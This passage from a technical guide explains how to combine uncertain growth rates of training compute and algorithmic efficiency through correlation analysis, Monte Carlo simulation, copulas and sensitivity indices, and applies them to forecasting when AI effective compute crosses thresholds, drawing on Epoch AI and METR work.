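The second row uses the comparison between transformers and LSTMs. If the transformer's advantage grows 2.4-fold for every tenfold rise in compute, compute growth of 0.70 OOM a year adds about 0.27 OOM a year to measured efficiency growth. Halving compute growth halves that addition. The third row uses a rough calculation by Whitfill and colleagues that includes human researchers and assumes their number keeps growing 1.6× a year.

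The difference affects forecasts because compute growth may not last. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer to complete and that investors will hesitate to commit hundreds of billions of dollars at once. Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows after about 2028. The model then predicts that AI agents will reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 if the trend continues.

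The proportional relationship comes from Whitfill and colleagues' assumptions about research, and the data don't confirm it. The time horizon and compute have both grown at steady rates, but this would also have happened if algorithms had improved steadily for unrelated reasons. Whitfill and colleagues found a roughly constant elasticity in the Llama and Qwen families, but they acknowledge that other models could explain it too.

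### Evidence for progress without more compute

Better data can raise efficiency at a fixed scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using different combinations of designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At that budget, newer data gave a 12-fold efficiency gain and newer designs a 3.7-fold gain. Improving both together multiplied efficiency by 1.57 a year. That is 0.20 OOM a year, a little under half the efficiency growth in the worked example.

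Improving both for six years at 1.57× a year gives about a 15-fold gain, a third of the 44-fold product of the separate gains. Multiplying efficiency gains from separate tests can therefore exaggerate progress. Patel and Han also suspect that careful data selection helps small models most. If so, some data gains shrink as compute grows, while the transformer's advantage increases.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, also found that a combination of compute-independent changes, which don't require scale, improved efficiency by up to 3.5× in experiments with small language models. They conclude that restricting access to hardware might slow progress but wouldn't stop it. An online comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, compares three model families on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, and reports a gain of more than 10× without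 distillation or synthetic data. Two of the families, Gopher and Cerebras-GPT, are transformers, so the switch from LSTMs can't explain the difference between them.

Epoch AI adds that capabilities improved in the year before its 2026 post without much growth in training compute, and considers better data a more likely explanation than scale-dependent algorithms. This is evidence against a strict link to the size of training runs, but weaker evidence against a link to research compute, because experiments can use much more compute than the final training run. In one of their checks, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training accounts for only a tenth of the total.

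More research labour could also weaken the link. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes an economic formula in which compute limits research but unlimited AI researchers could still speed up software progress about 30-fold. Whitfill and colleagues rule out this possibility by assuming that compute, not labour, limits progress.

We can't infer from scale-dependent algorithms how fast progress would be if compute stopped growing. As Forethought points out, the history suggests slower progress at constant compute, but today's much larger computers may allow algorithms that nobody has found yet.

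Algorithmic progress can also affect compute. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less* argues that better algorithms encourage developers to spend more on compute, which would make the future growth rates rise together even if compute had no effect on research. Overall, a positive correlation seems more likely than independence, but the evidence for data gains makes it unlikely that the two rates are exactly proportional.

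### Recalculating the worked range

With a correlation of r between the errors, the combined standard deviation is

s_E = √(s_C² + s_A² + 2r s_C s_A)

The table gives 90% ranges for the two efficiency intervals used earlier, 4.5 to 14.3 months and 2 to 22 months, both treated as 95% intervals. The central estimates are 13.5× and 15× a year.

| Correlation | Standard deviation with the narrower interval, OOM | Range with the narrower interval | Range with the wider interval |
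|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.087 | 9.7× to 19× | 3.8× to 60× |
| −0.5 | 0.123 | 8.5× to 21× | 3.4× to 67× |
| 0 | 0.150 | 7.6× to 24× | 3.1× to 74× |
| 0.5 | 0.173 | 7.0× to 26× | 2.8× to 82× |
| 1 | 0.194 | 6.5× to 28× | 2.6× to 90× |

If the errors have a correlation of 1, the combined range is the same as multiplying the low ends of the two 90% ranges together and the high ends together. With a correlation of −1, the combined standard deviation is the larger standard deviation minus the smaller one. Some uncertainty remains because the error in compute growth is too small to cancel the whole error in efficiency growth.

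With the narrower efficiency interval, a perfect positive correlation makes the range 29% wider in orders of magnitude (OOM) than no correlation does. With no correlation, switching to the wider efficiency interval makes the range 2.8 times as wide. The choice of efficiency estimate therefore matters much more here than the correlation.

### When the correlation is unknown

If the data behind both estimates are available, an analyst can resample the models and calculate both rates from each sample, which preserves any correlation that arises because the estimates share models. Otherwise, the simplest solution is to report the error range under several assumed correlations. For the two historical rates in the worked example, correlations from −0.5 to 0.5 would be a cautious choice.

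A correlation of 1 is not always the worst case. Correlation describes a straight-line relationship, but errors can be linked in other ways, such as moving together only when they are large. The table's ranges assume that the combined error is normal, but two normal errors with a known correlation don't always combine into a normal error.

An analyst can avoid assuming anything about the link by using wider ranges for the inputs. Each growth rate has a 5% chance of falling outside its 95% range. The chance that at least one does so is no more than 10%, however the errors depend on each other. Multiplying the ends of the two 95% ranges therefore gives a range with at least a 90% chance of containing the total:

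1.129 ± 1.96 × (0.0535 + 0.1403) = 0.749 to 1.509 OOM a year

The resulting range is 5.6× to 32× a year. Dividing the 10% unevenly between the two rates can narrow the range, but here it raises the lower end only to 5.7× and barely changes the upper end. For the wider efficiency interval, the narrowest such range is about 2.2× to 105×. These bounds are a form of probability bounds analysis. They hold however the errors are related, but can fail if the input ranges are wrong or too narrow.

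These ranges also don't cover a future slowdown. If compute growth halves and efficiency growth halves with it, effective compute grows 3.7× a year, below even the dependence-free range of 5.7× to 32×. The input of 4× to 6× a year describes uncertainty about past compute growth, so raising the correlation can't make the resulting range include a much slower future.

A forecast needs a separate allowance for changes in the trend. Suppose a forecaster assigns a standard deviation of 0.15 OOM a year to the difference between future and past compute growth. If efficiency growth is unaffected, adding this uncertainty in quadrature to the original 0.150 OOM gives a 90% range of 6.0× to 30× a year. Under the proportional model, a change in compute growth changes the total by 1.62 times as much, so the range widens to 4.6× to 40×.

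## Simulating when the formula is not enough

The formula gives an exact range only when both errors are normal. Most published efficiency intervals are lopsided, and forecasting models often cap growth or multiply one uncertain rate by another. Monte Carlo simulation handles these cases by replacing the algebra with repeated random draws.

### The procedure

1. Choose a probability distribution for each growth rate.
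2. Draw one value at random from each distribution.
3. Add the two values to get one possible growth rate for effective compute.
4. Repeat this many times and sort the results.
5. Read off the percentiles. The 5th and 95th are the ends of a 90% range, and the 50th is the median.
6. Add more draws and check that the percentiles barely change.

For the worked example, with normal distributions in OOM a year:

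```
repeat 1,000,000 times:
    g_C = random_normal(mean = 0.699, sd = 0.0535)
    g_A = random_normal(mean = 0.430, sd = 0.1403)
    store 10^(g_C + g_A)
sort the stored values
print numbers 50,000, 500,000 and 950,000
```

The program prints about 7.6, 13.5 and 24, the same values as the formula gives. With these inputs the formula is exact, so the match mainly confirms that the code works.

With 1,000 draws, the lower end would typically be off by about 2%. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so a million draws reduce it to less than 0.1%. The JCGM supplement on simulation, published as OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), recommends at least 100,000 draws for a 90% range but notes that no fixed number is always enough. It also describes a stopping rule, which is to run batches of 10,000 draws until twice the standard error of each result is below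 a chosen tolerance. For a standard deviation of 0.15 OOM, the tolerance is 0.005 OOM, and the worked example usually meets it within a few batches. More draws make the percentiles more precise but don't reduce the uncertainty in the growth rates.

Any stretch of the sorted results that holds 90% of the draws is a 90% range. OIML describes two common choices: the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles, and the shortest possible range. For the worked example, the shortest range in yearly multiples is 6.5× to 22×, compared with 7.6× to 24× between the percentiles. Percentiles are the better choice for growth rates because the same draws mark the 5th and 95th percentiles in both OOM and multiples, while the shortest range in OOM doesn't convert to the shortest range in multiples.

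### Three distributions for one interval

A published interval gives only two or three points of a distribution, and many distributions fit those points. The table shows how effective compute changes when the growth rate of efficiency follows a normal, lognormal or log-uniform distribution. In every case, compute growth is normally distributed and both efficiency intervals are assumed to be 95% intervals.

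| Distribution of efficiency growth, in OOM a year | Interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months: median and 90% range | Interval of 2 to 22 months: median and 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 13.5× (7.6× to 24×) | 15× (3.1× to 74×) |
| Lognormal | 13.6× (8.7× to 26×) | 15× (7.3× to 105×) |
| Log-uniform | 14× (8.6× to 31×) | 18× (7.2× to 250×) |

The normal and lognormal distributions keep the published central estimate, but the log-uniform distribution does not use it. A log-uniform distribution spreads probability evenly over the logarithm of the rate between two hard limits, so a rate between 0.2 and 0.4 is as likely as one between 0.4 and 0.8. The limits here lie slightly outside the published interval so that the interval contains 95% of the probability.

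For the narrower interval, the choice matters about as much as a moderate correlation between the errors. That is still enough for the formula to fail a test that OIML recommends, which requires both ends of the formula's range to agree with the simulation to within a tolerance, here 0.005 OOM. The formula's ends differ from those of the lognormal simulation by 0.06 and 0.03 OOM. OIML warns that the formula may fail when a non-normal input dominates the uncertainty, and here efficiency accounts for 87% of the variance.

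For the wider interval, the upper end more than triples between the first row and the last. The normal distribution also gives a 12% probability that methods became less efficient between 2012 and 2023, which is hard to believe. The log-uniform distribution instead puts too much probability near the fast end, well above the study's central estimate. It suits cases where an analyst knows only the limits. The lognormal is the best of the three because both intervals are nearly symmetrical in ratios.

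An analyst can avoid choosing a curve if the researchers publish their bootstrap results. Each refit of their model gives one growth rate, and the simulation can pick from those rates at random.

### A lognormal multiple or a lognormal rate

If the growth rate is lognormal, as in Tadepalli's model of self-accelerating AI research, the yearly multiple is ten raised to a lognormal power, so its upper tail is much longer than if the multiple itself were lognormal. The table compares the two assumptions for efficiency growth, using the interval of 2 to 22 months.

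| Percentile | Lognormal yearly multiple | Lognormal growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5th | 0.46× | 1.4× |
| 50th | 3.0× | 3.0× |
| 97.5th | 20× | 40× |
| 99th | 28× | 100× |
| 99.9th | 58× | 1,500× |

If a halving time is lognormal, the growth rate is too, because it equals a constant divided by the halving time. An analyst who fits a lognormal to a halving-time interval in months therefore gives the growth rate a long upper tail, perhaps without noticing.

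With a lognormal growth rate, the average yearly multiple is infinite. In a million draws from the right-hand distribution, the largest multiple would typically exceed a billion, and that one draw would add more than 1,000 to the average. Adding draws makes this worse, because they eventually include an even larger multiple. The median and the 90% range still converge as draws are added, so those are the figures to report.

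The figure of 1,500× efficiency growth a year comes from extending a smooth curve far beyond the data used to fit it. Nobody has evidence that efficiency might grow that fast. If a forecast depends on the top 1% of draws, the analyst should set an explicit upper limit and show how much the result changes when the limit is raised or lowered.

### Drawing correlated rates with a copula

Drawing the two rates separately assumes that their errors are independent. A correlation is easy to include when both distributions are normal, but correlating a normal compute rate with a lognormal efficiency rate requires a copula, a function that links separate distributions into a joint one. Clemen and Reilly, in *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis* (1999), recommend the normal copula, which takes its pattern of dependence from the normal distribution but works with input distributions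 of any shape.

Suppose the analyst wants a correlation of 0.5. One draw works like this:

1. Draw two independent values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, say 1.0 and 0.2.
2. Keep the first for compute. For efficiency, calculate 0.5 × 1.0 + √(1 − 0.5²) × 0.2 = 0.67.
3. Convert both values to percentiles of that normal distribution. They are the 84th and the 75th.
4. Look up the same percentiles in the chosen distributions. The 84th percentile of compute growth is 0.752 OOM a year, and the 75th percentile of lognormal efficiency growth is 0.524.
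5. Add them to get about 1.28 OOM, or 19× a year.

Over many draws, each rate keeps its own distribution, but high values of one tend to come with high values of the other. With the narrower efficiency interval, the 90% range is 8.7× to 26× when the draws are independent and widens to 8.0× to 28× when they are correlated.

The correlation in step 2 applies to the normal values, before the lookup. Clemen and Reilly prefer to specify a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values and so doesn't depend on the shape of either distribution. A rank correlation of ρ corresponds to a correlation of 2 × sin(πρ ÷ 6) in step 2, so 0.5 becomes 0.518.

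They also suggest a way to get a correlation from someone who doesn't think in correlations. The person imagines two independent cases, with compute growing faster in the first, and estimates the probability P that efficiency also grows faster in the first. The correlation for step 2 is then sin(π(2P − 1) ÷ 2). A probability of one half gives a correlation of zero, and two thirds gives 0.5. This probability is harder to estimate for a one-off event, such as the future of AI, than for people or share prices.

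People aren't very accurate at judging correlations. Clemen and Reilly asked 58 business students to estimate the correlations between pairs of financial returns, and their answers were off by about 0.25 on average, however the question was phrased. In the worked example, moving the correlation from zero to 0.25 or -0.25 changes the combined standard deviation by 8% or 9%, so a rough judgement is good enough.

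Leaving correlations out can also make a range too wide. Clemen and Reilly simulated the profit from an aircraft purchase, which depended on ticket prices, hours flown, the share of seats sold and operating costs. Some of the correlations were negative. The standard deviation of profit was $23,628 with independent draws and $20,206 with correlated draws, and the average profit was almost the same.

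### Keeping pairs from the bootstrap

If both growth rates come from the same list of models, the analyst can calculate both from each bootstrap resample and add them before moving on to the next. Suppose four resamples give these results, in OOM a year:

| Resample | Compute | Efficiency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 1.08 |

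The totals run from 1.08 to 1.17. If the analyst stored the two columns separately and drew from each at random, the totals could run from 0.98 to 1.27, because a low compute rate could then be paired with a low efficiency rate.

When the two studies use different but overlapping lists of models, the analyst can resample the combined list and run each study's calculation on the resampled models from its own list. Models from the same paper or family should stay together in a resample, since they share errors. This method also captures kinds of dependence that a single correlation can't describe. But like any bootstrap, it misses mistakes that affect the whole list.

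### The Direct Approach model

Epoch AI's Direct Approach interactive model, released in 2023, used Monte Carlo simulation to forecast when developers would have enough effective compute for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The forecast is now outdated, and Epoch switched off the interactive version in March 2024, but the model's design still shows how many uncertain inputs a simulation can combine and where they come from.

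Each run of the simulation draws one value for every input and then works forward year by year. Training compute is the money available for the largest training run multiplied by FLOP per dollar. For 2023, $61 million at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar gives about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute, which the model compares with a randomly drawn requirement. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of runs in which effective compute has passed the requirement by then.

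| Input | Default (80% range) | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline growth in efficiency | 0.4 OOM a year (0.244 to 0.775) | Data on computer vision models |
| Transfer multiplier | About 0.66 (0.36 to 1.2) | Internal poll |
| Limit on total efficiency gains | About 5 OOM (2.3 to 12) | Internal poll |
| Growth in spending | 146% to 246% a year | Data on past training runs |
| Largest share of world output spent on one run | 0.0137% to 1.46% | Epoch's tentative judgement |
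| Growth in chip performance | A projected path | Data on past chips |
| Extra gains from specialised chips | About 0.1 OOM a year (0.04 to 0.25), up to 250× | Internal poll for the rate |

The baseline is Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for computer vision. Progress towards transformative AI might be faster or slower than in vision, so the model multiplies the baseline by the transfer multiplier. The median answer from Epoch's staff implies progress about two thirds as fast as in vision.

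The limit stops efficiency from growing forever. If v is the gain that steady growth would have produced and l is the limit, the model uses

actual gain = l × (1 − e^(−v/l))

When v is a tenth of l, the formula removes only about 5% of the gain. When v reaches l, the gain is 63% of the limit, and after that it levels off. A limit like this is one reason to simulate, because a single standard deviation can't describe a distribution with many values clustered just below the limit.

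The compute requirement also depends heavily on polls of Epoch's staff. It starts from a published scaling law, but the staff supplied two further inputs. The first is how much text an AI would have to write before a judge could tell it from a human expert, with an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (word fragments). The second is how much more text human judges need than ideal ones, which Epoch calls perhaps the most subjective input in the model.

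Epoch's specification draws each input separately and gives no correlations, so the draws are independent. A run with rapid growth in spending is no more likely than any other to have rapid algorithmic progress. The model's structure still creates some dependence. Faster chip improvement makes each chip more powerful, but it also leads developers to replace chips sooner, after three years at 30% annual improvement compared with 12 years at no improvement. These two effects partly cancel in the number of FLOP a dollar buys.

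Inputs based on data could still change. In October 2023, Epoch raised its range for annual spending growth from 34–91% to 146–246% because it switched from the trend for the largest training runs to the trend for all significant ones. The range for baseline efficiency growth also changed twice that year, first from a poll's 0.35–0.75 OOM to 0.21–0.65 OOM, and then to its final values.

The specification in the appendix still lists the first of these ranges for efficiency and the old range for spending. Its formula for specialised chips also takes the larger of two numbers instead of the smaller one given in the description, so copying it would give every chip the full 250× gain from the first year. Anyone rebuilding a simulation should check its inputs against the current defaults.

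Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, the code for Tom Davidson's more detailed model of AI and the economy, instead sets each input by its 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles and lets users change the rank correlations between inputs. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes 10,000 draws from that model. Guesswork remains common in newer models. In the December 2025 version of the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, only some parameter values come from data, and its developers call the rest intuitive guesses.

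### Which input causes the uncertainty

The simplest sensitivity test changes one input at a time. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024) did this with the Direct Approach model, whose median date was then 2033. Raising both ends of the range for the amount of text tenfold moved the median to 2057. Assuming that human judges need only 2 to 5 times as much text as ideal ones, instead of about 7 to 433 times, moved it to 2076. Both inputs came from the internal poll.

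Such tests are easy to understand, but the results depend on how far the analyst chooses to move each input. They also miss interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Variance-based sensitivity analysis avoids both problems by dividing the variance of the result among the inputs. The shares are called Sobol indices, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. For a result Y and an input X, the first-order index is

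S = Var(E[Y | X]) ÷ Var(Y)

E[Y | X] is the average of Y when X is fixed and everything else varies. If that average changes a lot as X changes, X has a high index. The index is also the share of Y's variance that would disappear, on average, if we learned the true value of X.

Take just two inputs from the Direct Approach model, the baseline growth in efficiency and the transfer multiplier. The result is their product. A lognormal distribution fitted to the baseline's range has a variance of 0.203 in natural logarithms, and the multiplier's is 0.238. For a product of two independent lognormal inputs, the baseline's first-order index is

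(e^0.203 − 1) ÷ (e^(0.203 + 0.238) − 1) = 0.41

| | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline growth (data) | 41% | 52% |
| Transfer multiplier (poll) | 48% | 59% |

The first-order indices add up to 89%. The other 11% comes from an interaction, because an error in the baseline changes the result more when the multiplier is high. The total index adds this interaction to each input's own share, so the total indices add up to more than 100%. Although the baseline comes from data, the poll causes more of the uncertainty in the final rate of algorithmic progress.

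An analyst can estimate the baseline's first-order index by running the simulation twice, with the same baseline draws but new draws for everything else, and taking the correlation between the two sets of results. The index would be 1 if the baseline fully determined the results, because the two sets would be identical, and 0 if it had no effect, because they would be unrelated.

The indices depend on the scale of the result. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which removes the interaction and gives shares of 46% and 54%. For the worked example in OOM, the indices equal the variance shares from the formula, 13% for compute and 87% for efficiency. Yearly multiples can be a bad scale because, if the growth rate is lognormal, their variance is infinite and the indices are undefined.

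Standard Sobol indices also require independent inputs. If the two errors in the worked example had a correlation of 0.5, a quarter of the total variance would come from the covariance term, and there is no single correct way to divide that quarter between compute and efficiency.

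## Projecting effective compute and dating a threshold

At 1.13 OOM a year, the central projection for five years is growth of 5.6 OOM, or about 440,000×. The one-year range of 7.6× to 24× isn't enough to determine the range around that projection, which also depends on whether the same error recurs every year or each year has its own.

### How the error grows

Suppose effective compute grows at a constant but uncertain rate. The projection error then grows in proportion to time, so an estimate that is 0.1 OOM a year too high makes the five-year projection 0.5 OOM too high. Likewise, a 90% margin of 0.247 OOM a year becomes 1.2 OOM over five years. The 90% range for five-year growth is 4.4 to 6.9 OOM, or about 26,000× to 7.6 million×.

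Now suppose the analyst knows the average rate exactly, but an independent shock affects growth each year, such as a delayed data centre or an unusually good idea. Independent shocks add in quadrature, so the margin grows with the square root of time. A yearly margin of 0.247 OOM becomes 0.55 OOM after five years, which gives a range of 5.1 to 6.2 OOM, or about 120,000× to 1.6 million×.

The published intervals describe uncertainty in the slope of a trend, so their errors grow in proportion to time. The size of the yearly shocks has to come from somewhere else, such as the scatter of past growth from year to year. A forecast needs both terms, as well as the uncertainty in today's level:

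s(T)² = s₀² + T × s_w² + T² × s_g²

Here T is the number of years ahead, and s₀, s_w and s_g are the standard deviations of today's level, a yearly shock and the constant growth rate, respectively. The table gives 90% margins in OOM, with both s_g and s_w equal to 0.15. The last column also sets s₀ to 0.2.

| Years ahead | Unknown constant rate | Independent yearly shocks | Both, plus today's level |
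|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.55 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.78 | 2.6 |

With these inputs, uncertainty about today's level accounts for almost half of the variance after one year but only 6% after five, when uncertainty about the growth rate accounts for 79%. With larger shocks, the growth rate would take longer to dominate. If s_w were 0.3, the shocks would contribute more than the growth rate for the first four years.

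When recent training compute is secret, an analyst can estimate today's level from the fitted trend line, but this adds slope error. A trend line is most accurate near the middle of its data, which for the compute trend is about 2023. A projection to the end of 2031 is nearly nine years from that point, so its 90% margin for compute is about 0.8 OOM, compared with 0.44 OOM for five years of slope error.

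Changes in the growth rate can also persist. Suppose the rate shifts each year by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05 OOM and stays at its new value. In a five-year projection, the first year's shift affects all five years, the second year's affects four, and so on. The variance is 0.05² × (25 + 16 + 9 + 4 + 1), which gives a margin of 0.61 OOM. After ten years, the margin is 1.6 OOM. The margin grows more than proportionally with time, so small yearly shifts that hardly affect a two-year forecast can matter a lot in a ten-year one.

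### From a growth rate to a date

If a threshold is D orders of magnitude above today's effective compute, and growth is g OOM a year, the time needed is

t = D ÷ g

At the central growth rate of 1.129 OOM a year, the estimated time to reach a threshold 5 OOM away is 5 ÷ 1.129 = 4.4 years. The ends of the growth range, 1.376 and 0.882 OOM a year, give 3.6 and 5.7 years. Counting from December 2026, the central date is spring 2031, with a range from mid-2030 to mid-2032.

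The late side of the range is longer because the growth rate is in the denominator. Adding 0.247 OOM to the rate shortens the time by 0.8 years, but subtracting the same amount lengthens it by 1.2 years. The imbalance becomes much larger as the uncertainty grows. With the wider efficiency interval of 2 to 22 months, the range is about 2.7 to 11 years if the central rate stays at 1.13 OOM, or 2.7 to 10 years if it is based on the 7.5-month estimate that goes with that interval.

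That late end comes from draws in which methods get worse every year, which a normal distribution allows. If the growth rate of efficiency is lognormal instead, the 90% range is 2.5 to 5.8 years, which lowers the late end by more than four years but hardly moves the early end. An analyst who reports "up to a decade" from the normal distribution's interval should check whether the data or the choice of distribution produced that figure.

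The median is safer to report than the mean. A faster rate always gives an earlier date, so the median time to the threshold is D divided by the median growth rate. The mean depends on the slowest draws. With the wider interval and a normal distribution, the mean is mathematically undefined, and a few very slow draws can move the simulated average by years. A draw of 0.001 OOM a year, for example, puts the threshold 5,000 years away.

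About one draw in 400 from that distribution has zero or negative growth. If growth is negative, dividing 5 by it gives a negative time, which a program may wrongly sort among the earliest dates. Draws with zero or negative growth should count as "never" and go at the late end of the date range.

The threshold itself is usually uncertain too. Suppose it is 5 OOM away with a standard deviation of 1 OOM. The probability that effective compute is above the threshold after T years is

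P(T) = Φ((gT − D) ÷ √(s_D² + s(T)²))

where g and D are the central values, s_D is the standard deviation of the threshold, and Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a normal probability. The median is still D ÷ g, but the range widens.

| Sources of uncertainty | Median, years | 90% range, years |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | 4.4 | 3.6 to 5.7 |
| Growth rate, today's level and yearly shocks | 4.4 | 3.5 to 5.8 |
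| The same, plus the threshold | 4.4 | 2.8 to 6.6 |
| Growth rate with the wider efficiency interval, normal | 4.2 | 2.7 to 10 |
| Growth rate with the wider efficiency interval, lognormal | 4.2 | 2.5 to 5.8 |

An error of 1 OOM in the threshold moves the date by about 0.9 years. The threshold is uncertain by 20% of its distance and the growth rate by 13%, so in this example better knowledge of the threshold would narrow the range more than better knowledge of growth. For a threshold only 1 or 2 OOM away, the same 1 OOM error would far outweigh all other sources of error.

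### When training runs stop getting longer

Epoch AI used this kind of calculation to estimate when training runs will reach their maximum useful length. Its data on 38 leading language models show training time growing 1.4× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3× to 1.5×. But a very long run has a drawback, because the developer could have started later with better chips and methods.

The limit follows from a simple model. Suppose hardware and methods together improve at a natural-log rate of r per year, and a run must finish by a fixed date. A run of L years has L years of computing time, but it uses the chips and methods available at its start, which are e^(−rL) times as good as those available at the end. The product L × e^(−rL) is largest when L = 1 ÷ r. Epoch's central rates are 3× a year for algorithms and 1.35× a year for hardware performance per dollar, so r is 1.10 + 0.30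 = 1.40 and L is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. That matches Epoch's central estimate, which has an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

Epoch estimated when training time would reach the longest run by bootstrapping both the trend in training time and the estimate of the longest run. It repeatedly drew one result from each and calculated when the trend would reach that limit. The median date is May 2027, and the 90% range, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, is August 2025 to September 2029. As expected, the range extends further after the median (28 months) than before it (21 months).

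The length limit causes much of this spread. If training time follows its central trend, a limit of 6.1 months moves the crossing about a year earlier, and a limit of 14.2 months moves it a year and a half later. The limit depends most on the rate of algorithmic progress. At 10× a year, Anson Ho's best guess, the same model gives a limit of 4.6 months, which the trend in training time would have reached in mid-2025. Both parts of Epoch's calculation use its database of notable models, so sampling them separately leaves out any errors they share.

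A crossing would slow compute growth only if developers didn't compensate. If runs stopped getting longer in May 2027, growth would fall from 5× a year to about 3.6×, and a threshold 5 orders of magnitude away would take 5.0 years to reach instead of 4.4. Epoch notes that developers could instead train on more chips, either by building clusters faster or by spreading a run across several clusters.

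### Chip supply and the leading labs' share

Adding more chips to training runs gets harder if the chip supply grows more slowly than the runs do. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. The computing power behind the largest training runs has grown faster than this, even after subtracting the effect of longer runs, which is possible only if those runs take a rising share of the total.

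Frontier labs still have room to increase their share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a newsletter post with tentative figures, estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had grown around 4× a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. The post calculates that if the two companies start at 20% and their compute keeps growing a third faster than the world's, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

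The formula for dating a threshold also shows when the two companies would hold the world's entire stock. Their 20% share can rise at most fivefold. If their stock grows 4× a year and the world's grows 3×, they reach that limit in log 5 ÷ log(4/3) = 5.6 years, or by mid-2031. If the world's stock grows only 2.5× a year, in line with recent chip sales, they reach it in 3.4 years, by mid-2029. These dates assume that the two companies could buy everything, so their growth would probably slow earlier. Competition from Google, Meta and xAI would also make it slow sooner.

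After that, the companies could grow only as fast as the total. Epoch estimates that sustaining growth of 4× a year would then require spending on chips and data centres to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. If spending levelled off, progress would slow but not stop, because the stock of compute would still grow for several years and chips would still improve.

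Longer lead times could slow growth even before money or chips run out. Epoch AI's best guess in its analysis of lead times is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to them. A simple extrapolation of OpenAI's compute stock reaches a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but allowing for lead times delays it to around 2035. A constant-rate forecast with a narrow range around 2030 would miss the later date.

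The analysis applies most directly to a lab's total compute. A lab can keep enlarging its biggest training run for a while by giving it a bigger share of that total, but if the run now uses a tenth of the compute, this can add at most one order of magnitude.

### Signs of a speedup since late 2025

Recent evidence on capabilities suggests that growth has instead sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks that METR staff spent at the company, studying internal data and interviewing employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

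The main public evidence is a trend in AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the change, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also reports. METR attributed most of the current speedup to Anthropic's use of AI in research.

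If capability scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, a slope 1.9 times as steep means effective compute is growing 1.9 times as fast in OOM. In the worked example, that is 2.15 OOM a year. If training compute still grows at 0.70 OOM a year, efficiency must grow by the other 1.45 OOM, which is 28× a year instead of 2.7×. A threshold 5 OOM away would then take 2.3 years to reach, below the 90% range of 3.6 to 5.7 years.

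This conversion is fragile. The old efficiency rate comes from models released between 2012 and 2023, while METR's baseline starts in 2024. New training methods may also have raised the number of points gained per OOM, in which case effective compute growth has sped up by less than the scores suggest.

The estimate of the speedup also depends on which models the analyst includes:

- Adding recent unreleased models raised it from about 1.7 to about 1.9, according to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.
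- Including other developers' models lowered it to 1.4, as the data site Globaia reports. METR thinks this figure may be closer to the truth if Anthropic trailed the frontier in 2025, but too low if other labs' earlier models were better tuned to the benchmarks.
- Across all of METR's alternative choices, it ran from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

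For a forecast of the whole frontier, 1.4 is arguably the better match, because the compute trend also covers several developers. With it, effective compute grows by 1.58 OOM a year and reaches the threshold in 3.2 years. Outsiders can't check much of METR's wider judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts that AI-assisted research explains the change. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running discussion thread, the writer notes that the growth rate of OpenAI's scores similarly doubled in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, while Anthropic's scores didn't accelerate. Each company has therefore had one speedup of about 2×, and the frontier hasn't become four times as fast. Anthropic may have started large-scale training for reasoning later.

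Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared several possible trends, including a single straight line, separate straight lines for reasoning and other models, and curves that keep getting steeper. The separate lines fitted best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as the others, although one of the four measures of capability showed no acceleration. A sudden change to a new steady rate is easier to project than a continuing acceleration, but an analyst still has to discard much of the older data.

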